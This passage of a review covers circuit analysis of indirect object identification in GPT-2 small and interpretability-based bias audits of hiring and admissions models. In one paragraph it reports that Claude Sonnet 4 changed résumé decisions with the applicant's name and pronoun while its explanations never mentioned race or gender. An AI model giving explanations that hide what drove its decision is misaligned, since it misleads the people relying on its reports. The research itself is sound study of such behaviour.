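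One of the four circuits is the 26-head circuit from 2022. Automated methods found the other three, which consist of edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another. The researchers tested each circuit with mean ablation and with resample ablation, which uses the activations from a single ABC prompt instead of an average.

| Circuit | Size | Correct answers matched (mean ablation) | Errors matched (mean ablation) | Correct answers matched (resample) | Errors matched (resample) |
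|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 circuit | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 99.1% | 41.7% | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning | about 260 edges | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.7% | 17.6% |

There are only two names to choose from, so a circuit that doesn't reproduce one of the model's errors gives the right answer. Under mean ablation, the 2022 circuit corrected about 85 per cent of the model's mistakes. The usual measure, average logit difference, didn't reveal this because the circuit's value was close to the full model's. Under resample ablation, the circuits reproduced more errors but also lost some correct answers, so part of the gain may come from circuits doing the task less well.

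Zhang and colleagues tested whether the errors were close calls that any small disturbance would reverse. They paired 805 of the errors with correct answers that had the same gap between the two names' logits, to within 0.1. The 2022 circuit still matched 94.9 per cent of these correct answers but only 14.8 per cent of the errors. They also used ACDC to search for a circuit, giving errors half the total weight. Agreement on errors rose from 9.3 to 37.0 per cent, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7 to 91.0 per cent.

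### How the object and the right name cause errors

To find out what the 2022 circuit lacks, the researchers added attention heads at particular token positions and kept the additions that best reproduced GPT-2 small's errors, 63 in all. They tested the extended circuit on 26,000 new sentences, on which the model made 225 errors. The original circuit reproduced 14.2 per cent of these errors and the extended one 75.1 per cent, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3 to 98.9 per cent. Random additions with a similar structure never reproduced more than 41.3 per cent of the errors, so size alone does not explain the improvement.

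The extended circuit reproduced 137 errors that the original had missed, most of them involving the object word. For example, in "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the model ranks "Courtney" above "Sara". Information about "bone" alters what the S-inhibition heads pass on about the repeated name. The name movers then attend more to "Courtney" and copy it. When the researchers patched only this altered S-inhibition signal into the original circuit, the circuit gave the model's wrong answer in 120 of the 137 sentences.

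They also kept the sentence the same but replaced what the added heads had read from the object with what those heads would have read from "snack". This restored the right answer in 107 of the 137 sentences. When they repeated the test with the S-inhibition heads held at their earlier output, 68 of the 107 corrections disappeared. The object therefore acts largely, but not entirely, through the S-inhibition heads.

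The standard test of a circuit hides the object's effect on the answer. The ABC prompts in this study could have different objects, places and names, so averaging over them removes information about the particular object from every head outside the circuit. A circuit can then score well without explaining that effect.

The other influence comes from early processing of the correct name. Five heads in the first layer act at that name's position, and later feed-forward layers build on their output. Together they change the keys that the name movers use to find the name. When the researchers copied the changed keys at that position into the original circuit, the circuit reproduced the model's wrong answer in 35 of the 137 sentences. Copying the keys at other positions did not reproduce any of the wrong answers. With the changed keys, the ordinary name movers copy the correct name less, and the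 negative name movers suppress it more. In one sentence, this made the model choose Vanessa over Katie.

This second influence more directly challenges the idea that names are interchangeable labels, because it depends on how the model represents a particular name in its context. The experiment shows where the effect arises but not which property of "Katie" is responsible. It could be the name's frequency, its gender, its similarity to the other name or something no researcher would think to control.

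### The worst cases

Averages also hide the sentences on which a circuit does worst. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for these by pairing each of 1,000 IOI sentences with each of 1,000 ABC prompts and using resample ablation. For each pair, they measured the KL divergence between the full model's and the circuit's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. This measure is stricter than comparing two names, because a circuit also scores badly if it favours an unrelated word.

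The average divergence was 5.15. The highest was 14.64, for the sentence "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The full model strongly favoured "Tiffany", but the circuit's top three choices were "them", "the" and "Daniel", a name from the ABC prompt.

The eight objects in this dataset were a ring, kiss, bone, basketball, computer, necklace, drink and snack. The circuit did especially badly with "kiss" and "necklace", and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. When they used only ABC prompts with the same object and place as the original sentence, the average divergence fell to 0.59. Much of the mismatch therefore came from changing the object and place, which play no role in the published explanation of the task. The circuit still failed on some sentences, including one in which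 Stephen and Jacob have fun at the house and Jacob then gives someone a necklace. The full model favoured "Stephen" as the recipient, while the circuit favoured "Jacob".

The study broke down its results by object and place but not by name. All ten of the worst pairs in the first test have a woman's name as the right answer and a man's name as the repeated one, while the ABC prompts contain only men's names. Components outside the circuit may therefore carry information about gender. But the ten pairs come from only six sentences, and five of them share one ABC prompt. The pattern also disappears in the second test, where men's names are the right answer in seven of the ten worst pairs. This evidence only justifies running an experiment on gender.

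### Why prompts with "the keys" failed

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* seems to show that the object has a much larger effect. The paper tested GPT-2 small on 300 IOI prompts with eight different objects. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with "the keys", or 93.3 per cent, but on only 19 of the other 255. Across five random seeds for generating the prompts, the failure rate for "the keys" was between 75.0 and 93.3 per cent.

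They let the model continue the sentence and counted a success only if the first word was the right name. Most IOI experiments instead count a success if the right name has a higher logit than the wrong one, even if some other word has a higher logit than both. After "John gave the keys to", a natural next word is "the", as in "the keys to the car". That would count as a failure under their scoring even if "Mary" had a much higher logit than "John". The finding shows that the object can change what the model writes, but not that it makes the model confuse the two people.

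Munigety (2026, *From Correlation to Cause*) used the usual scoring and found no such collapse after replacing the objects and places in IOI prompts with new ones, including "key". The average logit difference was 3.47, compared with 3.73 for the original words. That average covers seven objects, so it could hide a weaker result for "key". Also, "a key" may not suggest "the" as strongly as "the keys" does.

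In the study that reported the 93.3 per cent figure, the first hypothesis was that the model was confusing door keys with cryptographic ones. Among the features examined with a sparse autoencoder, the one most strongly associated with failure had a label about encryption keys. It was active in 42 of the 61 failures and only 3 of the 239 successes. But removing it at every token position reduced the number of correct answers with "the keys" from three to two. With the other four seeds, a different feature had the strongest association with failure. The encryption feature seems to have responded to the word "keys" without causing the failures, although several features together, or an earlier layer, could still be responsible.

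The researchers thought their eight objects came from the original IOI experiment. But "keys" is missing from the standard list, both in the dataset that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso used and in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), another circuit study. This particular confound is therefore unlikely to affect most published IOI results.

### When both names repeat

According to the published explanation of the circuit, the model removes the repeated name and answers with the other one. That rule gives no answer if both names repeat. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this case by inserting "Mary was happy" into the usual sentence, just before John gives the drink. In a third version, they added another mention of Mary. The table gives the average logit differences.

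| Prompt | Full model | 2022 circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "John" repeats | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| "Mary" appears twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| "Mary" appears three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

GPT-2 small did worse on the new prompts, but when "Mary" appeared twice it still gave the right name about eight times the probability of the wrong one. The circuit did better than the full model, although it should have failed according to the explanation of how it works.

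Nainani and colleagues traced this advantage to the ablation. In the full model, the duplicate-token and induction heads respond to both repeated names, so some S-inhibition heads split their attention between "Mary" and "John". The circuit includes the duplicate-token and induction heads only at the second "John". Mean ablation therefore removes the signal that "Mary" has also repeated, leaving only "John" marked as the name to avoid.

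When the researchers restored the missing connections from the repeated "Mary", the circuit lost its advantage over the model. Its logit difference was close to the model's with three mentions of "Mary", but with two it went from 0.60 above the model's to 0.50 below it. They added no new heads, only 10 connections for the second "Mary" and another 10 for the third. Path patching on the new prompts also picked out the same heads, which is good evidence that the model uses the same components for a wider range of sentences. It is still unclear how the model decides which repeated name to suppress, though both the model and the new circuit did better when the right name came first.

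### Do different prompts give different circuits?

Circuits can differ even when the names come from the same pool, so a difference between a circuit found with men's names and one found with women's names does not by itself show that the model processes them differently. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that EAP-IG, one of the automated methods that Zhang and colleagues tested, finds noticeably different edges across several sets of 1,000 sentences drawn from one dataset. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that a component's importance in GPT-2 small varies from one IOI sentence to the next, even when researchers measure it exactly instead of approximating it. A comparison between groups of names therefore needs a baseline from repeated samples of one group, just as an audit needs within-group swaps.

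Some of the variation is systematic. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for every prompt that a model answered correctly and grouped the circuits by similarity. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear groups, depending on whether the right name came first or second. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the groups depended mainly on the wording of the template.

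In GPT-2 small, one of the main name movers received different information depending on whether the right name came first or second. When it came second, earlier heads marked it as the second item in a pair, and the name mover used that mark. When it came first, the name mover relied on more general cues about repetition and sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, so Franco and colleagues treat them as suggestive. They checked the groups against name order and wording, but not against the gender or origin of the names.

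The closest experiment on frequency used sequences of tokens rather than names. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) had five Pythia models copy these sequences. After "A B C D" and some other tokens, the prompt repeated "A B C", and the model had to produce "D". The researchers sorted tokens into four bands by how often they appear in the models' training text and added a mixed control group. They extracted three circuits for each group in each model, 75 in total.

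Circuits for rare tokens were larger than those for common ones and contained different connections. However, connections found only in one frequency band's circuits also improved performance on the other bands. A core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. The researchers conclude that the circuits look specialised but don't do different computations. When they trained small models on a task that required two distinct mechanisms, their method detected the difference, so it can find real specialisation. If names behave like these tokens, circuits for rare and common names could look different but work the same way. But copying random tokens doesn't draw on anything a model has learned about people.

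Munigety tested whether results carry over to new names. GPT-2 small was right every time with eight common names outside the original set of 16, and the main name mover heads kept their roles. The features found by a sparse autoencoder, which Munigety had trained on prompts with the original names, were less stable. Some of these features responded to individual names, and removing a name's feature lowered the logit difference for that name by between 0.30 (Eve) and 1.16 (Jane). None of the ten most selective features was the strongest for any new name. One other feature was strongest for Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate, another for Lucy and Emma, and a third for Peter and Paul. An autoencoder trained on only 16 names may lack features for others, so this does not show that GPT-2 itself groups the names this way. It does show that a feature-level explanation based on one list of names can fail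 on another, even when the main heads keep their roles.

### IOI without natural names

Researchers can make names interchangeable by replacing them with symbols that have no meaning. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained tiny models on a symbolic version of the task. Each sequence consists of a start marker, two different names, a repeat of one of them and a marker after which the model must give the answer. With six abstract names, there are 60 possible sequences (6 × 5 ordered pairs, times two choices of which name repeats).

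A model with one attention head gave each of the two names a probability of about one half. A model with two heads in a single layer, and no feed-forward layers, solved the task perfectly. One head mostly writes the sum of the two names, and the other mostly writes the difference between the right name and the wrong one:

(right + wrong) + (right − wrong) = 2 × right

The wrong name roughly cancels out. The cancellation isn't exact, because the second head also contributes some of the sum.

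The bare logic requires far fewer heads than the 26 in GPT-2 small's circuit. Adhikari suggests that the larger circuit is more complex because GPT-2 has to do many other tasks. The experiment can't show how much of the extra complexity comes from natural names, since the tiny models also had no grammar, objects or places to process. They saw all 60 sequences in training, so their perfect score isn't evidence that the solution would work for a seventh name.

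### What the usual names leave out

No experiment has yet tested whether what holds for six abstract symbols also holds for the full range of human names. One obstacle is the rule that each name must be a single token. An and Rudinger found that GPT-2's tokenizer keeps few Black or Hispanic women's names whole. A comparison of ethnic groups under this rule would therefore depend on a handful of names, and a difference might be due to one or two unusual names rather than the group.

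Names of several tokens would also change the task. A model combines the pieces of a name at its last token, but it has to begin its answer with the first piece. A name mover that attends to the end of the name would therefore have to write a different token from the one it attends to. Heads that detect repetition could also respond to a piece shared by two different names, such as "lee" if a tokenizer split it off the end of both Emilee and Ashlee. Munigety tried longer names such as Beatrice and Bartholomew but left them out of the feature analysis because GPT-2 splits them into two or three tokens.

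Gender would be easier to test, because the usual pool contains many single-token names for both men and women. Gender could matter even when the model picks the right name. In one sentence that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso examined, Justin gives a kiss to Erica, and the full model's second choice after "Erica" was "her". With two women in the sentence, "her" would be ambiguous. The usual logit difference doesn't include pronouns, so it would miss a change in how strongly the model predicts "her".

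A first test could use the 884 errors that Zhang and colleagues collected, without running the model again. If sentences with certain names, or with two names of the same gender, accounted for more than their share of the errors, the names would not be fully interchangeable even within the standard pool.

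## What happens when a bias audit looks inside the model?

Researchers can find directions along which a model's activations differ between groups of applicants, and neutralising these directions can reduce bias in admission and hiring decisions. In two 2025 studies, this worked better than telling the model not to discriminate. But the researchers learned the directions mainly by contrasting names, so the directions may reflect a name's frequency or token count as well as race. Two tests provide the best evidence that such directions reflect more than these properties of names, because they used one cue for race to learn the directions and another to measure bias. In one, neutralising a subspace learned from stated race reduced bias between applicants with different names. In the other, neutralising directions learned from names reduced a preference for applicants from historically Black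 colleges.

### From gender bias to path patching

In *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (2020), Vig and colleagues looked for the parts of GPT-2 models that link occupations to gender. They gave the models prompts such as "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Then they replaced "nurse" with "man". With R for the probability of "he" divided by that of "she", they calculated:

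total effect = R("man") / R("nurse") − 1

indirect effect = R("nurse", with one component's activations from "man") / R("nurse") − 1

Suppose R is 0.2 for "nurse" and 5 for "man". The total effect is 5/0.2 − 1 = 24. If copying one neuron's activation from the "man" run into the "nurse" run raises R to 0.3, that neuron's indirect effect is 0.3/0.2 − 1 = 0.5. Statisticians call an intermediate step like this neuron a mediator. Vig and colleagues found that a small part of the network accounted for much of the total effect.

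The second formula describes activation patching. The researchers who traced the IOI circuit later generalised it into path patching, so one of the main tools of circuit analysis came from a study of bias.

The cue in these prompts was a gendered word, so there is little doubt about what changed. Later researchers wanted to study race through names, which is how résumés usually convey it.

### Searching for a race subspace

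Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, asked two small instruction-tuned models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, to accept or reject invented applicants. Each admissions prompt named one of 20 universities and gave the applicant's name, grade average, number of clubs and number of strong recommendation letters. Each hiring prompt named one of 40 jobs and gave the applicant's name, experience, degree and number of referrals. The name was the only cue to race. The study used 100 names each for White, Black, Latino and Asian applicants, taking the Asian names from GPT-4 and the rest from An and colleagues' hiring audit.

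Gemma admitted 62.0 per cent of applicants with White-associated names and 49.8 per cent of those with Black-associated names. Llama hired 83.0 per cent of applicants with Asian-associated names and 50.0 per cent of those with White-associated names. The researchers looked for prompts that produced such gaps because they wanted a bias to study, so the figures don't show how biased these models usually are.

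To measure bias, the researchers gave the model the same qualifications under four names, one from each group, and took the standard deviation of the four decisions, counting an acceptance as 1 and a rejection as 0. They averaged this over all profiles and multiplied by 100. The score is 0 if all four applicants always get the same answer and 50 if two are always accepted and two rejected. When the prompt told Gemma not to discriminate, its admissions score rose from 13.5 to 19.6. Some other wordings made it reject everyone, which gives a perfect score of 0.

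Nguyen and Tan then looked for the part of the activations that carries race. Gemma has 2,048 numbers at each layer and token position. A direction is a fixed set of weights for these numbers, and the weighted sum, called the projection, measures how far the activations point that way. A subspace is a group of directions taken together. The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS), a method from 2023 that learns a subspace from examples:

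1. Take two profiles. In one example, Scott applies to Harvard with a grade average of 3.46, eight clubs and two letters, and Deandre applies to Northwestern with 1.61, no clubs and one letter.
2. Ask the model about Scott's profile under Deandre's name. Its answer is the one that the intervention should produce.
3. Run the model on the two original profiles and save the activations at one layer and token position.
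4. In Scott's run, replace the part of the activations inside the subspace with the same part from Deandre's run, and let the model finish.
5. Adjust the subspace to bring the output closer to the answer from step 2, and repeat with other pairs.

In symbols, the edited activations are:

new activations = Scott's activations outside the subspace + Deandre's activations inside it

The two applicants also have different qualifications. If the subspace carried grades, the edit would copy Deandre's grades along with his name and often give the wrong answer. The search therefore favors a subspace that carries the name's influence and little else. The researchers settled on 500 dimensions for Gemma, about a quarter of the total.

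On test profiles, the edit at the last token of the prompt produced the intended answer up to 85 per cent of the time for admissions and 84 per cent for hiring, where guessing would give about 50 per cent. At the last token of the name, accuracy reached only 66 per cent. Nguyen and Tan think it was lower there because names and universities differ in length, so the name tokens in the two prompts don't line up. Circuit researchers avoid this problem by using single-token names.

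### Averaging out the difference

To reduce the bias, the researchers replaced each applicant's activations inside the subspace with an average over applicants from all four groups. The table shows Gemma's acceptance rates before and after. In the last three tests, they applied a subspace learned from the ordinary admissions prompts to a different kind of prompt.

| Test | Asian | Black | Latino | White | Bias score |
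|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions, before | 58.0% | 49.8% | 51.8% | 62.0% | 13.5 |
| Admissions, after | 59.5% | 62.8% | 61.8% | 57.5% | 5.8 |
| Hiring, before | 63.8% | 62.0% | 62.3% | 69.5% | 8.6 |
| Hiring, after | 66.0% | 67.5% | 67.3% | 66.0% | 5.3 |
| Hiring with admissions subspace, before | 67.3% | 60.8% | 63.8% | 70.5% | 7.3 |
| Hiring with admissions subspace, after | 69.0% | 70.0% | 69.5% | 70.8% | 2.7 |
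| Profile as a list, before | 42.0% | 37.3% | 40.3% | 44.3% | 9.5 |
| Profile as a list, after | 1.3% | 5.3% | 4.8% | 3.8% | 3.1 |
| Race stated, before | 68.0% | 57.0% | 70.8% | 18.8% | 22.3 |
| Race stated, after | 73.3% | 76.3% | 78.3% | 68.8% | 4.8 |

The bias score fell by 57 per cent for admissions and 37 per cent for hiring, and the overall acceptance rate rose by 5 points or less. The admissions subspace also worked on the hiring prompts. But when the researchers put the same facts in a bulleted list, the edit made Gemma reject nearly everyone, so the low bias score for that format doesn't show that the edit succeeded.

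In the last test, the prompt stated the applicant's race instead of giving a name. Gemma had favoured White-associated names, but it accepted only 18.8 per cent of applicants described as White. Averaging inside the subspace reduced the score sharply, but so did averaging all the activations at that layer, which brought it to 5.1. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the subspace found with names also represents race when the prompt states it.

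Llama's results were worse. The admissions score fell by about a third, and White applicants were now ahead of Asian ones. In hiring, the intervention reversed the preference and made it larger. The acceptance rate for Asian-associated names fell from 83.0 to 19.8 per cent, while the rate for White-associated names rose from 50.0 to 84.5 per cent. The subspace clearly affected Llama's decisions, but an employer could not have used this edit to make hiring fair.

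Removing the subspace was riskier than averaging. It cut Gemma's admissions score to 2.6, but in hiring it made the model reject everyone, and so did removing 500 random dimensions. Circuit researchers likewise prefer mean ablation to zeroing.

### Realistic résumés

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested larger models on 111 real résumés from information technology. A name and pronouns together signaled race and gender, as in "Tamika Williams (She/her)" and "Todd Baker (He/him)". Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias.

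With a simple prompt, the instructions seemed to work, and the four open models showed gaps of less than 2 percentage points. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and text about its culture from a public careers page. In Mistral Small 24B, the gap in interview rates grew from 2 to 11 points in favour of applicants with Black-associated names. When the prompt included Meta's company text, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever a clear gap appeared, it favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men, even after the researchers deleted Meta's statements about diversity.

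The models' written explanations did not reveal the bias. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name and pronoun changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender. In one case it accepted Tamika Williams and rejected Todd Baker on identical qualifications. Both explanations mentioned the applicant's government and military background, but only Baker's gave it as a reason to refuse an interview.

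To reduce the bias from inside, the researchers needed access to the activations, so they worked with the four open models. They took their directions from the invented scenarios in Anthropic's *DiscrimEval*, not from the résumés:

1. Run the model on prompts about two groups, such as White and Black applicants, and average the activations for each group at every layer.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its usual spread and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction u.
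3. Project both group averages onto u and take the midpoint, b.
4. When the model reads a résumé, set the projection onto u to b at every token and every layer.

The last step is:

new activations = old activations − (projection onto u − b) × u

If the two group averages have projections of 4 and 2, every token's projection becomes 3, whoever the applicant is. Doing this for race and gender at once brought the gaps below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1. The researchers had tried setting the projections to zero, but this damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they could no longer give valid answers.

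The edit also affected other behaviour. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points. With the realistic prompts, Gemma-3 12B's average acceptance rate rose from 53.5 to 67.0 per cent, while Mistral's fell from 39.7 to 32.9. This might not matter to an employer filling a fixed number of interview places, but one who interviewed everyone the model accepted would hold more interviews with Gemma and fewer with Mistral.

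The directions transferred much better than Nguyen and Tan's subspace, both from invented scenarios to real résumés and from one company's text to another's. The two teams used different models, prompts and ways of finding directions, so it is hard to tell which of these explains the better transfer.

Karvonen and Marks also replaced the identifying details in the résumés with membership of a college's alumni network. Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, signalled Black applicants, and Georgetown and Emory signalled White ones. The models favoured the applicants from Howard and Morehouse, and the same internal edit to the models mostly removed the gap. The researchers admit that a college may also signal prestige or region, although they paired colleges of similar standing in the same city.

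### Before and after alignment training

Gao and colleagues suggested that training models as assistants explains why most recent models favour Black-associated names, but their audit did not vary this training. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) came closer to testing this in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*. They audited 29 models and compared ten before and after alignment training, which adapts a model to human instructions and preferences.

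Instead of a name, each résumé had a block stating the applicant's gender, race and disability status. Each model made 70,800 choices between two applicants, across 177 occupations. After alignment training, the models selected women 13 per cent more often than comparable men and Black applicants 8 per cent more often than White ones, but they selected disabled applicants 6 per cent less often than others.

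In the matched pairs, training increased the advantage for women by 396 per cent and that for Black applicants by 413 per cent. Before training, the models barely responded to qualifications either, and the weight they gave to qualifications rose by 235 to 352 per cent. Much of the increase in bias may therefore come from the models learning to do the task, although the effects of race and gender grew somewhat more than the effect of qualifications.

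The researchers looked inside only three of the ten pairs. They started with two applicants labelled as White men without disabilities, changed one label for the first applicant and recorded how the activations changed at the last token. Then they measured how far this change pointed towards choosing the first applicant:

decision effect = (activations with new label − activations with old label) · (output weights for "1" − output weights for "2")

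The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. A positive value means the label pushes the model towards the first applicant. In Olmo-3-32B, an open model from the research institute AI2, alignment training raised the effect at the final layer by 0.267 for women and 0.440 for Black applicants, and lowered it by 0.083 for disabled applicants. Averaged over all layers, the change for disabled applicants was also positive, at 0.049, but smaller than the other two.

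This measurement reads the model's activations without changing them. It shows at which layers a label begins to favour one answer, but captures only the part of the activations that points directly at the two answers. It could therefore miss information about disability that later layers still have to process. The researchers connect the pattern with Olmo's safety training data, where disability appeared less often than race or gender, especially in texts that argue for equal treatment. They did not test this by retraining the model on different data.

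### A direction for expertise

In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for a direction in a model's activations that tracks how competent a person seems, rather than the person's race or gender. They averaged the activations for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the average for sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic." The expertise score is the projection of the model's activations onto this difference. They tested Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B.

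In the first task, a user asked a work-related question and added a label, such as "For reference, I'm a woman, and I'm a developer." Moving the activations towards expertise made the answers harder to read, with longer words and sentences, and moving them the other way made the answers simpler. According to the paper's text, expertise scores differed between groups, but the difficulty of the answers did not. For example, Gemma-2-2B's expertise scores were higher for White and Black users than for Hispanic and Asian users. However, the caption to the same results reports no significant differences by gender or race.

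For the second task, hiring, the researchers used the résumés from Karvonen and Marks's study, with names signalling race and gender. Moving Gemma-2-2B's activations one way along the expertise direction raised its hiring rate from 49.6 per cent to 74.6 per cent, and moving them the other way lowered it to 24.8 per cent. Without this edit, none of the models hired one group significantly more than another.

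The researchers' main conclusion is that the models' internal signals differ between groups even when the models' decisions don't. Their appendix contradicts this for hiring, where it reports no significant group differences in the expertise scores either. The largest racial difference in the appendix comes from a second direction, which the researchers built from relevant and irrelevant résumés. In Gemma-2-9B, the average score on this direction was about 15.97 for Black-associated names and 15.44 for White-associated ones. The difference would favour Black applicants, but the hiring rates were nearly the same.

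Moving Llama's activations away from the expertise direction cut its hiring rate from 95.3 to 41.2 per cent. But in the unedited runs, the few applicants Llama rejected had slightly higher expertise scores than those it accepted. Pushing on a direction can therefore change a model's decisions even if that direction does not explain how the model ordinarily decides. The same caution applies to the NameTrace experiment, in which adding a favourable direction changed which person a model chose.

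### When a patch works for the wrong reason

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how a patch can succeed by activating a part of the model that normally does nothing. They start with a network small enough to work out by hand. It takes a number x, computes three hidden values and returns x:

hidden values = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x

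The third value carries the input to the output. The first also varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0.

Suppose a researcher patches from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, where the hidden values are (1, 0, 1). Patching the third value gives (1, 0, 5) and the correct output, 5. Patching along the direction halfway between the first and second values gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Both patches work equally well judged only by the output, but the second patch uses information from the first value, which does not affect the output, to change the second value, which is normally 0.

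The researchers then found the same effect in GPT-2 small, using names. In the IOI task, the S-inhibition heads send the name movers a signal to avoid either the first or the second name in the sentence. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for this information in the residual stream just after the S-inhibition heads, and another in a feed-forward layer that the original circuit study had found unimportant. The table shows how far each patch reduced the logit difference. At 100 per cent, the right and wrong names have equal logits on average, and above that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

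| What they patched | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction from DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without the part the next step ignores | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the three patches have similar effects. In the feed-forward layer, patching the direction removes almost half of the logit difference, but most of this effect depends on activations that cannot affect the output by themselves. Patching the whole layer slightly helps the model. The names, objects, places and templates in the test were all new, so the direction was not just overfitted to its training sentences. The researchers could find such a direction even after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

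Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), the developers of DAS, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. The feed-forward patch changed which name the model preferred in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything, not as an illusion. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that, because several components contribute to the same signal, one that shifts half the logit difference matters even if it rarely changes the answer on its own.

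The reply also criticizes the test of removing the ignored part. In the small network, the third value is the right one to patch, but removing the ignored part of its direction lowers the output from 5 to 1.8 because the remaining direction is shorter. Restoring it to full length brings the output back to 5, but the same correction also gives 5 for the misleading direction, so the test cannot distinguish the two in this network. Wu and colleagues conclude that such directions are real facts about how a network represents information. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in their small example, but base their claim about GPT-2 on other evidence, such as the result of patching the whole layer.

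Makelov and colleagues consider dormant pathways less likely in the residual stream, because everything the model has computed at a given position passes through it. Nguyen and Tan edited the residual stream, so their race subspace is probably not a dormant pathway. This does not establish what the subspace represents.

### Race, frequency or token count?

In DAS, the intended answer is the one the model gives after a name swap, and no step refers to race itself. If replacing Scott with Deandre changes the decision because Deandre is a rarer name, or because the tokenizer splits it, a subspace that encodes rarity or token count will pass the test just as well. The researchers call the result a race subspace, but "name subspace" would fit the procedure better.

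Their name lists give real grounds for this concern. Tokenizers keep White-associated names, such as Jack, Scott and Jane, whole far more often than Black-associated names, such as Lakeshia, Shaneka and Demarcus. Some of the Asian names, such as Li Wei and Lan Anh, are two words long, while all names in the other groups are single words.

Subtracting one group's average activations from another's, as Karvonen and Marks did, has the same weakness. Roughly:

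difference between groups = race part + frequency part + token-count part + other parts

Suppose race and name frequency each have their own direction in a model. Typical White-associated names are at 1 on both, and typical Black-associated names are at 0 on both. The difference between the two groups' averages then points halfway between the race and frequency directions. Moving every name to the midpoint along this line puts typical names from both groups at 0.5 on both, so any gap between them disappears. But a rare White-associated name starts at 1 for race and 0 for frequency, and a common Black-associated name starts at 0 for race and 1 for frequency. Both are already at the midpoint, so the edit doesn't change them. If the model's decisions depend on race, it will still treat these two applicants differently, even though an audit with typical names would show no gap.

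The table shows which tests could help to rule this out. "Not reported" means that the study gives no result for such a test.

| Study | Cue to race or gender | Names kept out of training | Another kind of cue | Other prompts | Names matched on frequency or tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Tan | First names | Not reported | Stated race, with mixed results | Hiring worked, list format failed | Not reported |
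| Karvonen and Marks | Names and pronouns | Not reported separately | College, which worked | Real résumés and company details, which worked | Not reported |
| Wang and colleagues (29 models) | Labels | No names used | Not reported | 177 occupations, one résumé format | No names used |
| Fuentes and Mueller | Labels for questions, names for hiring | Expertise direction built without names | Labels and names, in different tasks | Two tasks | Not reported |

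Testing on new names matters because DAS can learn the peculiarities of a short list. Makelov and colleagues found that overfitting was a concern when they trained it on few names. Nguyen and Tan had 400, which should reduce the risk, but new names drawn from the same kinds of lists would still have the same differences in frequency and token count.

In a stronger test, Nguyen and Tan changed the cue by running their label experiment in reverse, learning a subspace from prompts that stated the applicant's race and gave no name. Name frequency cannot have shaped this subspace, since it was learned without names. Averaging within the subspace lowered Gemma's bias score on prompts with names from 12.0 to 4.4, better than either comparison edit. But it also raised the acceptance rate by 12 points and left applicants with White-associated names 7 points ahead of those with Black-associated names,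 about half the original gap.

The college experiment is evidence for the same conclusion, because a direction that encoded only the frequency of first names should not affect a preference for Morehouse over Emory. However, a direction that encoded the rarity of words in general might affect it. The main results also include no comparison with random directions, so they don't show whether any edit of this size would reduce the gap.

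Race labels remove the confounds of names but can have their own. In the study of 29 models, the labels were "White" and "Black or African American", which differ in length. This difference matters less when comparing a model before and after alignment training, because both versions are given the same labels.

None of these studies reports the most direct check, comparing names within one group. If a direction encodes only race, Jack and a rare White-associated name should have about the same projection onto it. So should two names from the same group when one is a single token and the other is split into several tokens.

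## How should names be chosen and compared?

Suppose a hiring model calls back 60 per cent of applicants with single-token names and 56 per cent of applicants whose names the tokenizer splits. A split name costs 4 percentage points whatever race it suggests. In the auditor's name pool, 80 per cent of the White-associated names are single tokens, but only 30 per cent of the Black-associated ones are. The average callback rates are then:

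White-associated names: 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 56 = 59.2 per cent

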